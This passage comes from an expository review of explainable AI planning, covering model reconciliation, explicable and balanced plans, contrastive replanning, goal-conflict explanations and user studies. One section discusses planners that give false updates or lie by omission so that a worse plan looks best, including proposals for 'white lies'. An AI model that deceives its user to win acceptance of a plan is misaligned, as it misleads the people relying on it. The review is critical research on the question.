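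To find a minimally complete explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues search through the models the user might hold after various updates. The search begins with her present model. A planner computes the best plan in that model, and the program checks whether the robot's plan is as good. If it is worse, the program repeats the test on all the models one update away, then on those two updates away, and so on. The first model in which the robot's plan is optimal gives the shortest explanation. In the example, the program rejects the commander's own map and the three maps with one update, then finds the right pair of updates among the three maps with two. It never tests the eighth map, which is the robot's own.

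Among models with the same number of updates, the program first tries those whose latest update concerns an action in the robot's plan or in the plan the user currently expects. It therefore tries corridors A and B before the storeroom door. This order cannot make it miss the answer, because as long as the explanation is incomplete, at least one missing update must concern an action in one of those two plans. Updates to other actions would not change how the two plans compare.

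The researchers tested the search on three standard planning tasks: stacking blocks, delivering packages and directing rovers. They created the user's models by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from the planner's model. In the block-stacking problems, the two models differed in ten places, and minimally complete explanations contained two or three updates. In the package problems, the models differed in only five places, but the explanations needed four or five updates, so they could leave out very little. How much an explanation can leave out evidently depends on how many of the user's mistakes matter to the plan.

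The search is slow because it has to solve a planning problem for every model it tests. In one block-stacking problem, the time rose from 18 seconds with three differences to 6,850 seconds, nearly two hours, with ten. A rescue robot can't wait that long, so Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a shortcut that replaces the test for optimality with three quicker checks. First, the plan must work in the updated model. Second, either the plan must have a lower cost there than before the update, or the plan the user expected must now fail. Third, each of the robot's actions must contribute something that a later action or the goal needs. In two of the four package problems, the shortcut returned three updates where a complete explanation needed five. In the corridor example, the shortcut could likewise stop at "B is open", which passes all three checks although the commander would still prefer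 A.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022), Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati established the problem's worst-case difficulty by proving that deciding whether a small enough explanation exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a neural network's decision is in the same class, so by this measure the two forms of explanation are equally hard. The class fits the search, which has to find the right set of updates and, for each candidate set, rule out every lower-cost plan. The problem is in a lower class than planning itself because the robot's plan is given and, if all actions have the same cost, any lower-cost plan is also shorter than the robot's.

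### Explanations that survive later news

A complete explanation can stop working when the user learns something else that is true. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a real robot with a wheeled base and one arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm lowers the torso automatically. To carry a block to another place, Fetch plans to pick it up, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. The user doesn't know these requirements, so tucking the arm looks pointless.

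The single update "driving requires a tucked arm" is a minimally complete explanation. But suppose the user later reads in the manual that driving also requires a lowered torso. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so she thinks the plan lacks a step. The plan looks wrong to her again, even though the explanation and the manual are both true.

An explanation is monotonic if the plan remains optimal in the user's model whatever other differences she learns about afterwards. For Fetch, the shortest monotonic explanation has two updates: "driving requires a lowered torso" and "tucking the arm lowers the torso". It can leave out that driving requires a tucked arm, because the plan will still be optimal if she learns that later. The minimally complete explanation isn't part of the monotonic one, so a robot that starts with the minimally complete one and extends it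 later may have said something unnecessary. In the rescue example, the two corridor updates are already monotonic, because learning about the storeroom door can't make any other route better.

To find a monotonic explanation, the program searches in the opposite direction, starting from the robot's model and looking for the largest set of differences that can remain undisclosed, in any combination, without making the plan look wrong. The explanation must include all the other differences. If leaving out a set of facts makes the plan look wrong, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. In block-stacking problems with ten differences, it examined between 32 and 128 of the 1,024 possible models. It still took between five and eighteen minutes on the four block-stacking problems for which the researchers timed both searches, while the search for minimally complete explanations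 took about two minutes at most. The search that lasted nearly two hours was part of a separate test. The extra time seems worthwhile for a robot that works with the same person for months, but less so for a single rescue.

### Taking a route the commander will accept

The robot can also reduce the need for explanations by changing its plan. It can choose an explicable plan, which is one close to what the user expects, even if another plan would be better in the robot's own model. The planner searches for a plan that the robot can carry out and that is as close as possible to optimal in the user's model.

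In the example, the explicable plan is the detour, because the robot can't take A and, according to the commander's map, it can't take B. The detour costs the robot 3 more than B would. It isn't quite what the commander expected either, because she believes A would cost 5 less than the detour, but she can see how it will get the robot to its destination. The robot can only choose from plans it can carry out, and there may be none that the user would find reasonable.

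The robot can also combine explaining and conforming. If it takes the detour and reports only "A is blocked", the detour becomes the best route on the commander's map. Sreedharan and colleagues call this a balanced plan. Their planner minimises a weighted sum of the cost of the plan, the cost of communicating the explanation, and a penalty for whatever still puzzles the user afterwards. If nothing may be left to puzzle the commander, the robot can either take B and send two updates or take the detour and send one. If each update costs *e*, the total cost is 6 + 2*e* for B and 9 + *e* for the detour. B is better if *e* is below 3, and the detour is better if *e* is above 3, as it might be when the radio link is poor or the commander is busy with an injured firefighter.

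A commander who can watch the robot needs even less explanation. When it drives through corridor B, she can see that B is open, so the robot only has to tell her about A. Sreedharan and colleagues' planner treats both messages and ordinary actions as steps that can change what the user believes. It can therefore choose an action partly because of what the user will learn from watching it.

### What people did with the explanations

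*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up to the 2017 paper with the same main title, tested these ideas on people. In the first part of the study, participants played the robot. Each saw an accurate map with a planned route and a teammate's faulty map, and had to convince the teammate that the route was correct and optimal by marking changes on the faulty map. They did this for 12 routes.

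Twelve participants received only those instructions, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another ten were also told to use as little information as they felt was necessary, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. The researchers conclude that people prefer such explanations when communication is limited. But the second group's instructions, to make the route correct and optimal on the teammate's map with as little information as possible, almost define a minimally complete explanation. The result shows that people can work one out on a small map, but mostly don't unless asked. The researchers suggest that the first group marked every difference because there were few of them and there was no time limit.

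The participants were more certain that map updates were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many added comments in their own words. Some compared the cost of the route with that of particular alternatives. Others left out blockages that the teammate would learn about anyway by seeing the robot drive past. The 2017 algorithm compares costs internally, but its explanations only list map updates. It also doesn't leave out facts that the user will observe for herself, although the later work on balanced plans takes account of what she can see.

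In the second part, 27 people played the commander. They saw 12 maps that might be out of date, asked the robot for its route on each, and had to judge whether it was optimal or merely workable. They could also request an explanation, which appeared as changes to their map, or pass. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. The researchers warned them that they would lose 400 points for accepting an impossible route, though no such route appeared. Participants received 10 dollars, plus a bonus of up to 10 more for a high score.

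On half of the maps, everyone saw the robot's optimal route, and the explanation was a full list of differences, a plan patch or a minimally complete explanation, assigned at random. On the other maps, some people saw a balanced or an explicable route instead. Most of those who requested an explanation then judged the route correctly. This was true even on maps where a plan patch showed only that the route was workable, so people noticed when an explanation didn't show that a route was the best. Most participants also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

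The averages show what the robot pays for conforming to expectations:

| Type of plan | Updates in the explanation | Cost of the plan to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| optimal for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| balanced | 1 | 8.5 |
| explicable | none | 16 |

Moving from optimal to balanced plans saved 1.5 updates and raised the plan cost by 3. Saving the last update raised it by another 7.5. These figures come partly from different maps, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that one well-chosen sentence can spare a robot a long detour.

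People requested explanations about equally often for optimal and balanced plans, both of which looked wasteful on their maps. They requested them much less often for explicable plans, but still in about a third of cases, even though these routes were already the best ones on their maps. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests partly to the scoring. A correct answer earned 70 points more than a wrong one and each request deducted 5, so asking improved the expected score if it raised the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. They also point out that people don't plan optimally. Someone who can't easily tell that a route is the shortest has a reason to ask, even if her map is accurate.

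Some people requested explanations for nearly every puzzling route, others rarely did, and few fell in between. A robot that balances explanation against conformity would therefore do better to learn each user's preference than to aim for the average.

The study has several limits. The researchers recruited the participants in the first part by emailing students, and those in the second were between 19 and 31 years old. None of them was responsible for a real rescue. The researchers had supplied the map, so the system had an exact record of what each person believed. The robot and the participants differed only in their maps, whereas a real commander might also be wrong about what the robot can do or what it is trying to achieve. Many participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, but the robot never proposed a route that would fail. The study therefore cannot show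 whether these explanations help people to distrust a robot when they should.

### When nobody knows what the commander believes

Outside the laboratory, a robot has to guess what its user believes. Sreedharan and colleagues represent such guesses by marking some statements in the user's model as uncertain and giving each a probability. Four uncertain statements allow 2⁴ = 16 possible models, and a conformant explanation makes the plan optimal in all of them.

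The program can build two models instead of checking all sixteen. One resolves every uncertainty in the way that makes the goal easiest to reach, and the other in the way that makes it hardest. If the robot's plan works in the hardest model, it works in all of them, and it is the best plan in every model if no other plan beats it in the easiest one. The program can use the same method for several listeners by combining their different beliefs into a single uncertain model.

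With this approach, the robot will sometimes tell people what they already know, which Sreedharan and colleagues think could annoy users and reduce their trust. If the robot isn't sure whether the commander has heard about corridor A, it can ask her instead. If she has, it only needs to add that B is open. A planner can work out in advance which questions are likely to shorten the explanation most.

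If the system has no model of the user, it may still be able to learn from other people's reactions. Sreedharan and colleagues describe showing people a plan along with various pieces of information, collecting their judgements, and training a program to predict which steps a similar person would find puzzling. The system then looks for the set of messages that takes the least effort to communicate and leaves no step that the program predicts will be puzzling. This requires data from people who resemble the eventual user, and there is seldom time to collect it during a disaster. The system could instead assume that the user simply knows less detail than the planner, an approach that the Mars rover case will illustrate.

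All of these methods assume that the robot's model is correct. That is plausible for a robot that has just driven past the rubble, but less so for software that helps a fire commander plan. Sreedharan and colleagues describe planning software of this kind, RADAR, which lets the user reject an update. In their example, the commander asks why the plan keeps alerting fire chiefs. RADAR replies that a chief must be alerted before either rescuers or large fire engines are sent out. She accepts this for the rescuers but not for the engines, so RADAR corrects its own model and plans again.

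A planning model can also contain a mistake that nobody has identified. A search can find the smallest change that makes a failed plan work, but that change may be silly, such as letting the robot drive through rubble. *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?* (Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to pick out the more likely changes. It tests a language model alone and combined with a conventional search, and describes the results as promising. A similar estimate of what people are likely to believe could help a robot guess its commander's mistakes, though a plausible guess may still be wrong about that particular commander.

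*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh, 2021) extends the method beyond planning by writing both models as collections of logical formulas. Something needs explaining if it follows from the system's formulas but not from the user's. The explanation is a smallest set of the system's formulas that makes it follow for the user too. This approach covers questions unrelated to costs or routes, and it can use existing logic solvers. It also shows why deleting false beliefs matters. If the commander's formulas include "A is open" and the robot adds "A is not open" without deleting the first, her formulas contradict each other. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so they would prove that the robot's plan is the best one and that every other plan is too.

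### When people do not replan perfectly

The definition of a complete explanation also assumes that the user has the same planning ability as the planner, as Chakraborti and colleagues noted in 2017. If she has to compare hundreds of routes, an explanation can be complete by this definition and still leave her confused.

One remedy is to let the commander name a foil, the alternative plan she has in mind. The updates then only need to show that the robot's plan is at least as good as that alternative. If she asks "why not the detour?", "B is open" is enough, because 6 is less than 9. The next example, a family's scheduling problem, shows how a system can answer such questions by planning again. Another remedy is to present the explanation more clearly.

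*VizXP* (Kumar, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2022) tested whether pictures help. The researchers recruited 200 people online for a delivery task with two cities, two aeroplanes, two trucks and one package. To know what each person believed, they first taught everyone a faulty version of the task and asked for a plan that worked in it. Some versions omitted the rule that aeroplanes can fly only between hubs, and others gave the wrong starting place for the package. The researchers excluded 30 people who could not produce such a plan or failed the attention checks.

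The remaining participants learned that their information had contained a mistake. One group of 83 read the correction as text, and the other 87 also saw it in diagrams. One diagram showed the positions of the vehicles and the package, and another showed which conditions each action in the participant's own plan needed. Both groups then answered seven questions about the explanation and tried to correct their plans.

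People who saw the diagrams answered 5.4 of the seven questions correctly on average, compared with 4.8 for people who saw only text (p = .022). They also corrected their plans more often, 70.1 per cent against 62.7 per cent, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = .30). Kumar and colleagues expect the difference to become significant in a larger study. It would if the percentages stayed the same, but they might change with more participants. Eleven people answered at least six questions correctly and still failed to correct their plans, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to slips in entering the plan.

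Everyone in this analysis had already produced a working plan for the faulty task, although an option to test plans may have helped some of them do so by trial and error. After a correction to a single rule or a single location, about three in ten people with diagrams and nearly four in ten with text alone failed to produce a working plan. The plan did not have to be optimal, although the definition of a complete explanation expects the user to find an optimal one. Some of the failures may have been slips, as the researchers suspect, but there were too many to assume that people who receive an update will reason correctly from it.

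### Can the robot make a bad plan look good?

A false update can make a plan acceptable. Suppose the commander has an accurate map and the robot takes the detour by mistake. The single false update "B is blocked" would make the detour look like the best route. It would also pass the test for completeness, which checks only whether the route is best on the updated map, not whether that map is accurate.

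Chakraborti and colleagues ruled out false updates in 2017 by requiring each update to agree with the planner's model. They acknowledged that without this requirement a planner could give explanations that are false according to its own model, which would raise serious ethical concerns. A designer could delete the requirement without changing the rest of the search, and might be tempted to, because allowing false updates as well as true ones may produce a shorter explanation. It never produces a longer one, since the true explanations are still among the candidates.

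Sreedharan and colleagues observe that a search for lies has many more possible updates to consider, so telling the truth may at least be easier to compute. This is a weak safeguard, because they also mention ways to narrow the search, such as allowing only lies that remove something from the user's model, and suggest that language models could help invent believable new facts or actions.

In two 2019 papers, Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask whether such lies are always wrong and consider cases in which a lie would benefit the human and the robot as a team. A robot might tell a white lie because the true explanation would take too long to understand in an emergency, or plant a false belief that leads its teammate to act more effectively. Sreedharan and colleagues report that lay people in their user studies seemed open to such lies if they were guaranteed to improve the team's results.

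Agreeing in a survey to a lie with a guaranteed benefit is very different from discovering, after a failed rescue, that the map was false. To guarantee that lying about corridor B will benefit the commander, a robot has to be right about the whole operation, and its sensors may be faulty or its information out of date. Sreedharan and colleagues add that people may judge a robot that lied much more harshly than one that made an honest mistake.

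Kumar and colleagues reject all false explanations. They argue that truthfulness should be an ethical pillar of these systems and may also help them earn trust. Truthfulness here can only mean that every statement agrees with the system's model, which may be wrong about the world. In one respect, this is easier to enforce with model reconciliation than with free-form explanation, because each update is a separate statement that an investigator can compare with the planning model.

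Lies by omission are harder to exclude. Kumar and colleagues concede that a truthful system may leave out information and so allow users to reach wrong conclusions. This happens with the balanced plan in the rescue example. The robot takes the detour and truthfully reports that A is blocked. The commander accepts the detour as the best route only because she still believes that B is blocked too. The robot knows that B is open and would be faster (6, compared with 9 for the detour). The commander might have wanted the robot to arrive sooner, but the explanation gives her no reason to ask.

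Requiring explanations to be monotonic would prevent this. A monotonic explanation must still hold when the user has all the robot's information. The detour has no such explanation because it isn't the best route on the robot's map, so the robot would have to take B or admit that a better route was available. But it could no longer save a busy commander's time by relying on her mistakes.

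## A family's afternoon: answering a user's "why not?"

Model reconciliation needs a record, or at least a guess, of what the user believes. A system can answer without that if the user names the alternative she has in mind. Suppose a parent uses a planner to organise her afternoon. She has three goals: shopping, worth 1 point to her; cooking dinner, worth 2; and taking her children to their match, worth 3. Dinner and the match are both in the evening, so she can't do both. The planner proposes shopping and the match, for 4 points, and she asks, "Why not cook dinner?"

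The example comes from *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026). A system could answer her by making a second plan that includes dinner, so she can compare the two. It could also tell her which of her other goals she would have to give up.

### A second plan, with dinner

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) worked out the first method in detail in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*. Their program turns the user's question into a constraint, adds it to the planning model, and runs the same planner again. Here the constraint is that the plan must include cooking dinner. If the model includes the parent's points, the planner returns shopping and dinner, for 3 points. The program checks that the new plan is also valid in the original model, then displays the two plans side by side, with their costs and the differences in colour.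 The parent can see that dinner would replace the match and lower her total by one point.

The program writes the constraint into the model, so the planner needs no changes. It adds a new fact, *has cooked dinner*, which is false at the start and can be made true only by the action *cook dinner*. It then adds this fact to the goal, so every valid plan must contain the action. Similar additions can require or forbid an action during a certain period.

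The parent can keep asking questions until she is satisfied. Each one adds a constraint to the original model or to one she has already restricted. When she stops, she may have accepted the first plan, preferred a later one, or rejected them all, and the program cannot detect which. The program doesn't need her mental model, but she must use the planner's names for actions and objects.

A planner can obey a constraint without doing what the user had in mind, as in the earlier example of the two delivery trucks. In another example, from Krarup and colleagues, two warehouse robots deliver two pallets in 20 minutes, and a user asks why neither robot sets up a particular shelf. In the new plan, which takes 23 minutes, a robot sets up the shelf but neither robot uses it. The researchers then require the action to contribute to a goal, by marking every fact that depends on it and requiring one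 of the goals to be marked. The resulting plan takes 29 minutes. A robot puts a pallet on the shelf, picks it up again and drives on to the pallet's real destination, so the user still doesn't know whether the shelf had a sensible use.

Replanning is usually fast enough for a conversation. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about twelve standard planning problems. For each problem, the median question added less than 4 seconds to the original planning time. The planner found no plan for 86 of the questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. Some of the constraints led to better plans, because the planner didn't guarantee an optimal one. In a problem about stacking crates, one constraint shortened the plan by a third.

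### What people ask about a plan

To find out which questions such a program should handle, Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of plans in three settings whose rules they knew. The participants asked 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions, 6 were "what" questions and 5 were "how" questions. The researchers sorted them by the foil that each question implies:

| Question | Number asked |
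|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan at all? | 75 |
| Why this action at this point, and not that one? | 35 |
| Why is that action not in the plan? | 17 |
| Why are these two actions in this order? | 10 |
| Why is this action outside a certain period? | 6 |
| Why is this action not earlier, or not later? | 6 |
| Why is this action not within a certain period? | 2 |
| Anything else | 17 |

The parent's question belongs in the third row. The program can turn questions of the first seven types into constraints, which covers 151 questions, or 90 per cent. The remaining 17 include all the "what" and "how" questions and six "why" questions about other matters, such as the animation.

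The 90 per cent figure depends on how one reads the first row, where Krarup and colleagues take the foil to be a plan without the action. But as Fox and colleagues observed, someone who asks "why did you do that?" may only want to know what the step is for. If the parent asks why she is driving to the sports centre, it may be enough to say that the match is there, and showing her a plan without the drive is a roundabout way of doing so. In the timing experiment, the planner also failed to find a plan most often for this type of question, in 30 of 120 cases. Krarup and colleagues suggest that some of the forbidden actions may have been indispensable. Telling the user so would answer the question very well, but a planner that has run out of time can't establish it.

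The participants' familiarity with the rules probably matters too, because people have to know roughly what is going on before they can object to it. Krarup and colleagues contrast their result with a study by Penney and colleagues, in which people assessed an agent that played the strategy game StarCraft. More than 70 per cent of the questions in that study were "what" questions, mostly about things people couldn't see.

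Krarup and colleagues then tested the program on 20 volunteers, who imagined that they worked in the warehouse. All of them could ask questions and receive new plans. For ten of them, the program also highlighted the differences between the plans and their costs, while the other ten saw the plans side by side and had to find the differences themselves. On average, people with highlighting asked 5.1 questions and spent 24.2 minutes with the plan and the program, while the others asked 3.7 questions and spent 21.1 minutes. Asked on a five-point scale whether they were satisfied with the explanations, people with highlighting gave a median answer of 4.0 ("somewhat agree") and the others 3.0 ("neutral").

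Krarup and colleagues report a p-value of about one in ten million for this difference (t = 5.57). With one score per person, the p-value would be nearer .00003, so they seem to have treated each person's several answers as if they came from different people. The result would be significant either way, but it shows only that people like having differences pointed out. Both groups received new plans, so the study can't show whether replanning is better than no explanation. It also measured satisfaction but not understanding.

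People in the highlighting group commented that the comparisons were useful, but they also wanted the program to explain "the rules for the plan" and to give an argument for choosing one thing over another. The program showed them two plans with the differences coloured, and they had to work out that argument themselves.

### Which goals exclude each other

Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues, in *A new approach to plan-space explanation*, proposed in 2020 to answer "why not A?" with the goals that A would exclude. Their method is meant for oversubscription planning, in which the user has more goals than any plan can achieve. For the parent, the possible combinations of two or three goals are:

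| Goals | Possible? | Points |
|---|---|---|
| shopping and dinner | yes | 3 |
| shopping and the match | yes | 4 |
| dinner and the match | no | – |
| all three | no | – |

Each goal is also possible on its own. A minimal unsolvable subset is a set of goals that no plan can achieve together, although a plan exists for every smaller set one can make by leaving some of them out. It is the formal version of a goal conflict. The only one here is {dinner, match}. The set of all three goals is impossible as well, but it isn't minimal, because it remains impossible without shopping. (The running text of Fouilhé and colleagues' paper gives the conflict as two separate sets, {dinner} and {match}. This is a misprint, since either goal is possible alone, and their diagram has the right set.)

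A minimal correction set is a set of goals that the user can give up to make all the others achievable, with none given up needlessly. There are two here, {dinner} and {match}. Giving up shopping doesn't help, and she doesn't need to give up both dinner and the match.

A correction has to remove at least one goal from every conflict. If the shop were open only while the parent would be cooking, that would add the conflict {shopping, dinner}. Giving up the match alone would no longer be enough, but she could resolve both conflicts by giving up dinner, losing 2 points, or by giving up both shopping and the match, losing 4.

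To answer a question about a plan, a program takes the set *T* of goals that the plan achieves and the set *Q* of goals the user asks about. It finds every conflict within *T* ∪ *Q*, removes the goals in *Q* from each, and keeps the smallest sets that remain. In the original example, *T* is {shopping, match} and *Q* is {dinner}. The only conflict is {dinner, match}, and removing dinner leaves {match}, so the program can reply, "Because then you would have to give up the match." If it had found no conflict, the user could have added dinner without giving anything up. If a conflict lies wholly within *Q*, the goals the user asked about can't all be achieved together, even if she gives up other goals.

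Finding all the conflicts takes much longer than looking up an answer. Three goals have eight subsets, and nineteen have 524,288. A program can skip many subsets, since adding goals to an impossible set never makes it possible, but the number of conflicts can still grow exponentially with the number of goals. Eifler and colleagues' program therefore computes all the conflicts before the user asks anything, so somebody has to list the possible goals in advance. These goals can include preferences about how the plan unfolds, such as doing the shopping before sports.

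### What the parent learns from each answer

The second plan gives the parent a feasible afternoon, with its times and its cost, but it is only one possible plan with dinner. If the planner had needlessly left out shopping as well, she would have seen 2 points instead of 3 and might have concluded that cooking leaves no time for the shops. The goal conflict rules out every plan with both dinner and the match, including plans that nobody has looked at. *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues) explains that replanning compares the user's plan with one alternative, whereas the paper's approach gives what all such alternatives have in common. However, the conflict doesn't show her what the rest of her afternoon would look like.

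The conflict is more useful if she insists on both dinner and the match. The planner will then find no plan, and Krarup and colleagues leave explaining such failures to future work. Goal conflicts can answer "Why is there no plan?" in the same way they answer her first question. An unsolvable task may contain many conflicts, so *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) reports only those that involve a goal the user has just added. The task was solvable before she added that goal, so these are the conflicts she needs to know about.

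Goal conflicts also don't depend on points. Eifler and colleagues acknowledge that if the points were fixed and known, a program could calculate the best afternoon and the parent wouldn't need to ask anything. They have in mind people who are still deciding, and who may change their priorities when they learn what a goal would make them give up. A parent who hears that dinner means missing the match might decide to order a pizza, or might realise that the children have played every day this week and could do with a proper meal.

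Neither answer tells her why dinner and the match clash. The planning model contains the reason, which is that both are in the evening. If she thinks the match starts at two o'clock, being told she would have to miss it will only puzzle her. She needs her belief corrected, which model reconciliation would do. Eifler and colleagues leave the question of why goals conflict to future work.

### Do goal conflicts help people choose?

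In *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022), Eifler, Brandao and colleagues tested whether people make better choices with these explanations than without them. They recruited lay users online for three tasks. In Parent's Afternoon, participants arranged a family's errands and activities, with goals such as "Grandma and friend are not together in the car". In Transport, they delivered packages with limited fuel, and in Rovers, they chose observations for a Mars rover with limited energy and limited times for sending data.

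Participants repeatedly selected the goals they wanted to enforce, and a planner searched for a plan that achieved them. Half could also ask why a plan didn't satisfy a goal, or why there was no plan. Each goal was worth a fixed number of points, which the planner and the explanation program had no access to. Participants earned £5, plus up to £2.50 for a high score. Each task had 100 runs, 50 with explanations and 50 without, and many people took part in more than one task. Participants had up to 30 minutes for the main problem.

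The group with explanations had the higher average score in all three tasks, but the size of the advantage varied a good deal. The last three columns give the p-values for the difference in average score, where values below .05 usually count as significant:

| Task | Goals | Conflicts | After 9 minutes | After 18 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's Afternoon | 13 | 25 | .01 | .01 | .01 |
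| Transport | 15 | 37 | .46 | .01 | .01 |
| Rovers | 14 | 102 | .16 | .65 | .88 |

The explanations helped early in the family task and after a while in the delivery task. In Rovers, people without explanations caught up. Eifler and colleagues point out that experience with the tool mattered more in Rovers, which had the most conflicts and combined limited energy with limited times. Among people who had used the tool before, those with explanations did better, but even this difference could be due to chance (p = .40 after 30 minutes).

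Participants nevertheless rated the explanations about equally helpful in all three tasks, at 6 out of 7 on average, even though the explanations made no measurable difference to the final score in Rovers. People's opinion of an explanation is evidently a poor guide to whether it has helped them.

The researchers also excluded people who had access to explanations but never asked a question. This was reasonable, since an explanation that nobody requests can't help. But the group without explanations couldn't ask questions, so the researchers couldn't remove its less engaged members in the same way. Some of the advantage may therefore come from comparing people who were willing to explore with a more mixed group.

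When Eifler and colleagues asked the group without explanations what they would have liked to know, 16 per cent of the answers described dependencies between goals, which is what the other group had received. Another 14 per cent were about the planning model, and goal conflicts don't answer such questions. People wanted to know whether a truck could go back the way it came, or whether a guitar could stay at the music lesson.

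### Asking in ordinary words

Participants in that study chose their questions from a fixed interface. Fouilhé and colleagues, including Eifler, built a system that lets people type questions in their own words. A language model translates each question for the formal program that computes the conflicts, then translates the result back.

If the parent types "How can I find time to cook dinner?", the language model identifies the question type ("how") and the goal (dinner). The system shows her this interpretation so that she can spot a mistake. The formal program then looks for a correction that keeps dinner and returns {match}. The language model words the reply: "You'd need to cancel the sports match." It is instructed to rely only on the conflicts and corrections it has received.

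The system distinguishes six types of question, which the researchers collected from future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. If there is no plan, users can ask why, or how to make the task solvable. If there is a plan, they can ask why it leaves out a goal, what would happen if they enforced that goal, whether the plan can include it, and how. The system answers "Can I cook dinner?" with a plain no if dinner would mean giving up something already in the plan. Fouilhé and colleagues chose this rule because, in the sample answers they collected, human planners never considered dropping a goal that the plan already achieved.

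They justify this division of labour by citing evidence that language models can't plan reliably on their own. This reason may not last, since one of the two papers they cite for it is titled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025). A better reason applies however well language models plan. A goal conflict means that no plan of a certain kind exists, and being good at finding plans doesn't establish that. A formal program can prove it, at least for its planning model.

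Fouilhé and colleagues compared this interface with a template interface, in which people picked questions from a menu and received lists of conflicts or corrections in fixed wording. They recruited 131 lay participants online and assigned 66 to the language-model interface and 65 to the templates. After a practice task, everyone had 15 minutes to plan a day for a parent and two children. The task had 19 goals, 224 conflicts and 313 corrections, and the highest possible score was 27 points. The best solution gave up the parent's drink with friends, which was worth 3 points, the most any goal was worth, but kept mowing the grass, which was worth 1. Anyone who started with the most valuable goals, a fairly common strategy in the 2022 study, would therefore have missed the best solution.

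| | Language model | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, out of 27 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| Participants who reached 27 | 10 of 66 | 9 of 65 |
| Average time in minutes | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Average number of questions | 11.4 | 22.8 |

The difference in scores is far too small to be significant. People with the language model asked half as many questions, but they didn't necessarily need less information, because a single question such as "Can I enforce any other goals?" makes the system consult the formal program once for every remaining goal. On average, their 11.4 questions led to 41.7 consultations, nearly twice as many as in the other group.

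People with the language model gave higher average ratings on every questionnaire item. The difference was significant for the two items on whether the explanations helped them improve their plans and made the task less difficult. Since the scores were practically the same, these ratings show that people preferred the interface, and the 2022 study is a reason not to infer more from them.

Fouilhé and colleagues also found that people who asked the language model more questions tended to score higher (r = .328, p = .007), but found no significant correlation with the templates (r = −.160, p = .20). They take the first result as a sign that the system has potential for users who engage with it. But participants chose how much to ask, and those who were more motivated or better at this kind of puzzle may have asked more questions and scored higher for other reasons. The number of questions also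 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in scores. To find out whether asking helps, researchers would have to vary the number of questions themselves, for instance by limiting it for a randomly chosen half of the users.

This study had no group without explanations, because the 2022 study had already made that comparison on a simpler family task. Participants saw only which goals each plan achieved, not the plans themselves, so the study shows how people choose between goals but provides little evidence about whether they understand a sequence of actions.

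### How reliable is the translation?

The researchers checked a random sample of 100 questions and found that the language model, GPT-4.1-mini, had identified both the type and the goals correctly in 91. They chose this small OpenAI model from April 2025 partly for its speed and low cost. In most of its mistakes, the model either asked for a clarification it didn't need or treated a new question as a follow-up and replied without consulting the formal program. The second kind is more serious because the reply isn't based on any new computation, though it may sound just like one that is.

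Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure whether the replies were correct, saying that the correctness of a summarised explanation is hard to measure. A single conflict, such as the one between dinner and the match, needs no summary, but when there are 224, the language model has to leave out most of them and can easily leave out one that matters. In a worked example from the model's instructions, the user has enforced seven goals, which contain five conflicts. Giving up the parent's cooking of lunch resolves three of them, but the other two remain until the daughter, Alice, also gives up going out. A summary that mentioned only lunch would be true but incomplete, and the parent would still have an impossible day. The templates avoid this risk by listing every relevant set, but few people will read such long lists to the end.

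The language model can also turn a new wish, such as "never bring kids shopping", into a formal goal, but the researchers switched this off for the study so that everyone would solve the same problem. They also computed all the conflicts beforehand because doing so takes a long time. In everyday use, a parent who thought of a new goal halfway through might have to wait for an answer, and if the model mistranslated her goal, she could get a correct answer to a question she hadn't asked.

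### When users don't know what to ask

Both kinds of answer depend on the user having an objection and being able to put it into words. In a pilot study, Fouilhé and colleagues found that lay users often struggled to do so. They used the explanations less than the researchers had intended, and their questions covered a narrow range. Being free to ask anything may have made this harder, because an empty text box doesn't show what the system can answer.

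The researchers therefore added a component that offers one to three questions as buttons after each new set of goals the user tries. In the main study, people in the language-model group asked 61.7 per cent of their questions by clicking a suggestion. Fouilhé and colleagues calculate this share from 1,679 questions, although 66 people asking 11.4 questions each would have produced only about 750. They don't explain the gap, so the exact percentage is uncertain.

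Borgo and colleagues offered similar help in 2018. In their system, the user picks a step in the plan and chooses a replacement from a list of the actions possible at that point. They provided a list because the number of alternatives a user might think of is potentially infinite. But the list helps only a user who has already found a step she dislikes, whereas the suggestions of Fouilhé and colleagues can also help someone who has no objection yet.

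The questions a system suggests influence what people find out. Participants with the language model asked "can" questions far more than any other type, and Fouilhé and colleagues think this may be because the system often suggested asking whether any other goals would fit. That question is useful for collecting points, but it only looks for additions to the current plan, so it won't lead anyone to discover that the drink with friends has to be dropped. To discover that, the user has to question a goal she already has, and a system that doesn't know her priorities can't easily tell which goal to suggest she question.

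Half of the conversations ended after one question and one reply. Those users may have learned what they needed, or may not have known how to continue. People with domain expertise should find it easier to object, since they usually have a plan of their own in mind. Fouilhé and colleagues expect them to ask more complex questions than lay users, but have not yet tested the system with experts.

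## A Mars rover explained to an operator and to an engineer

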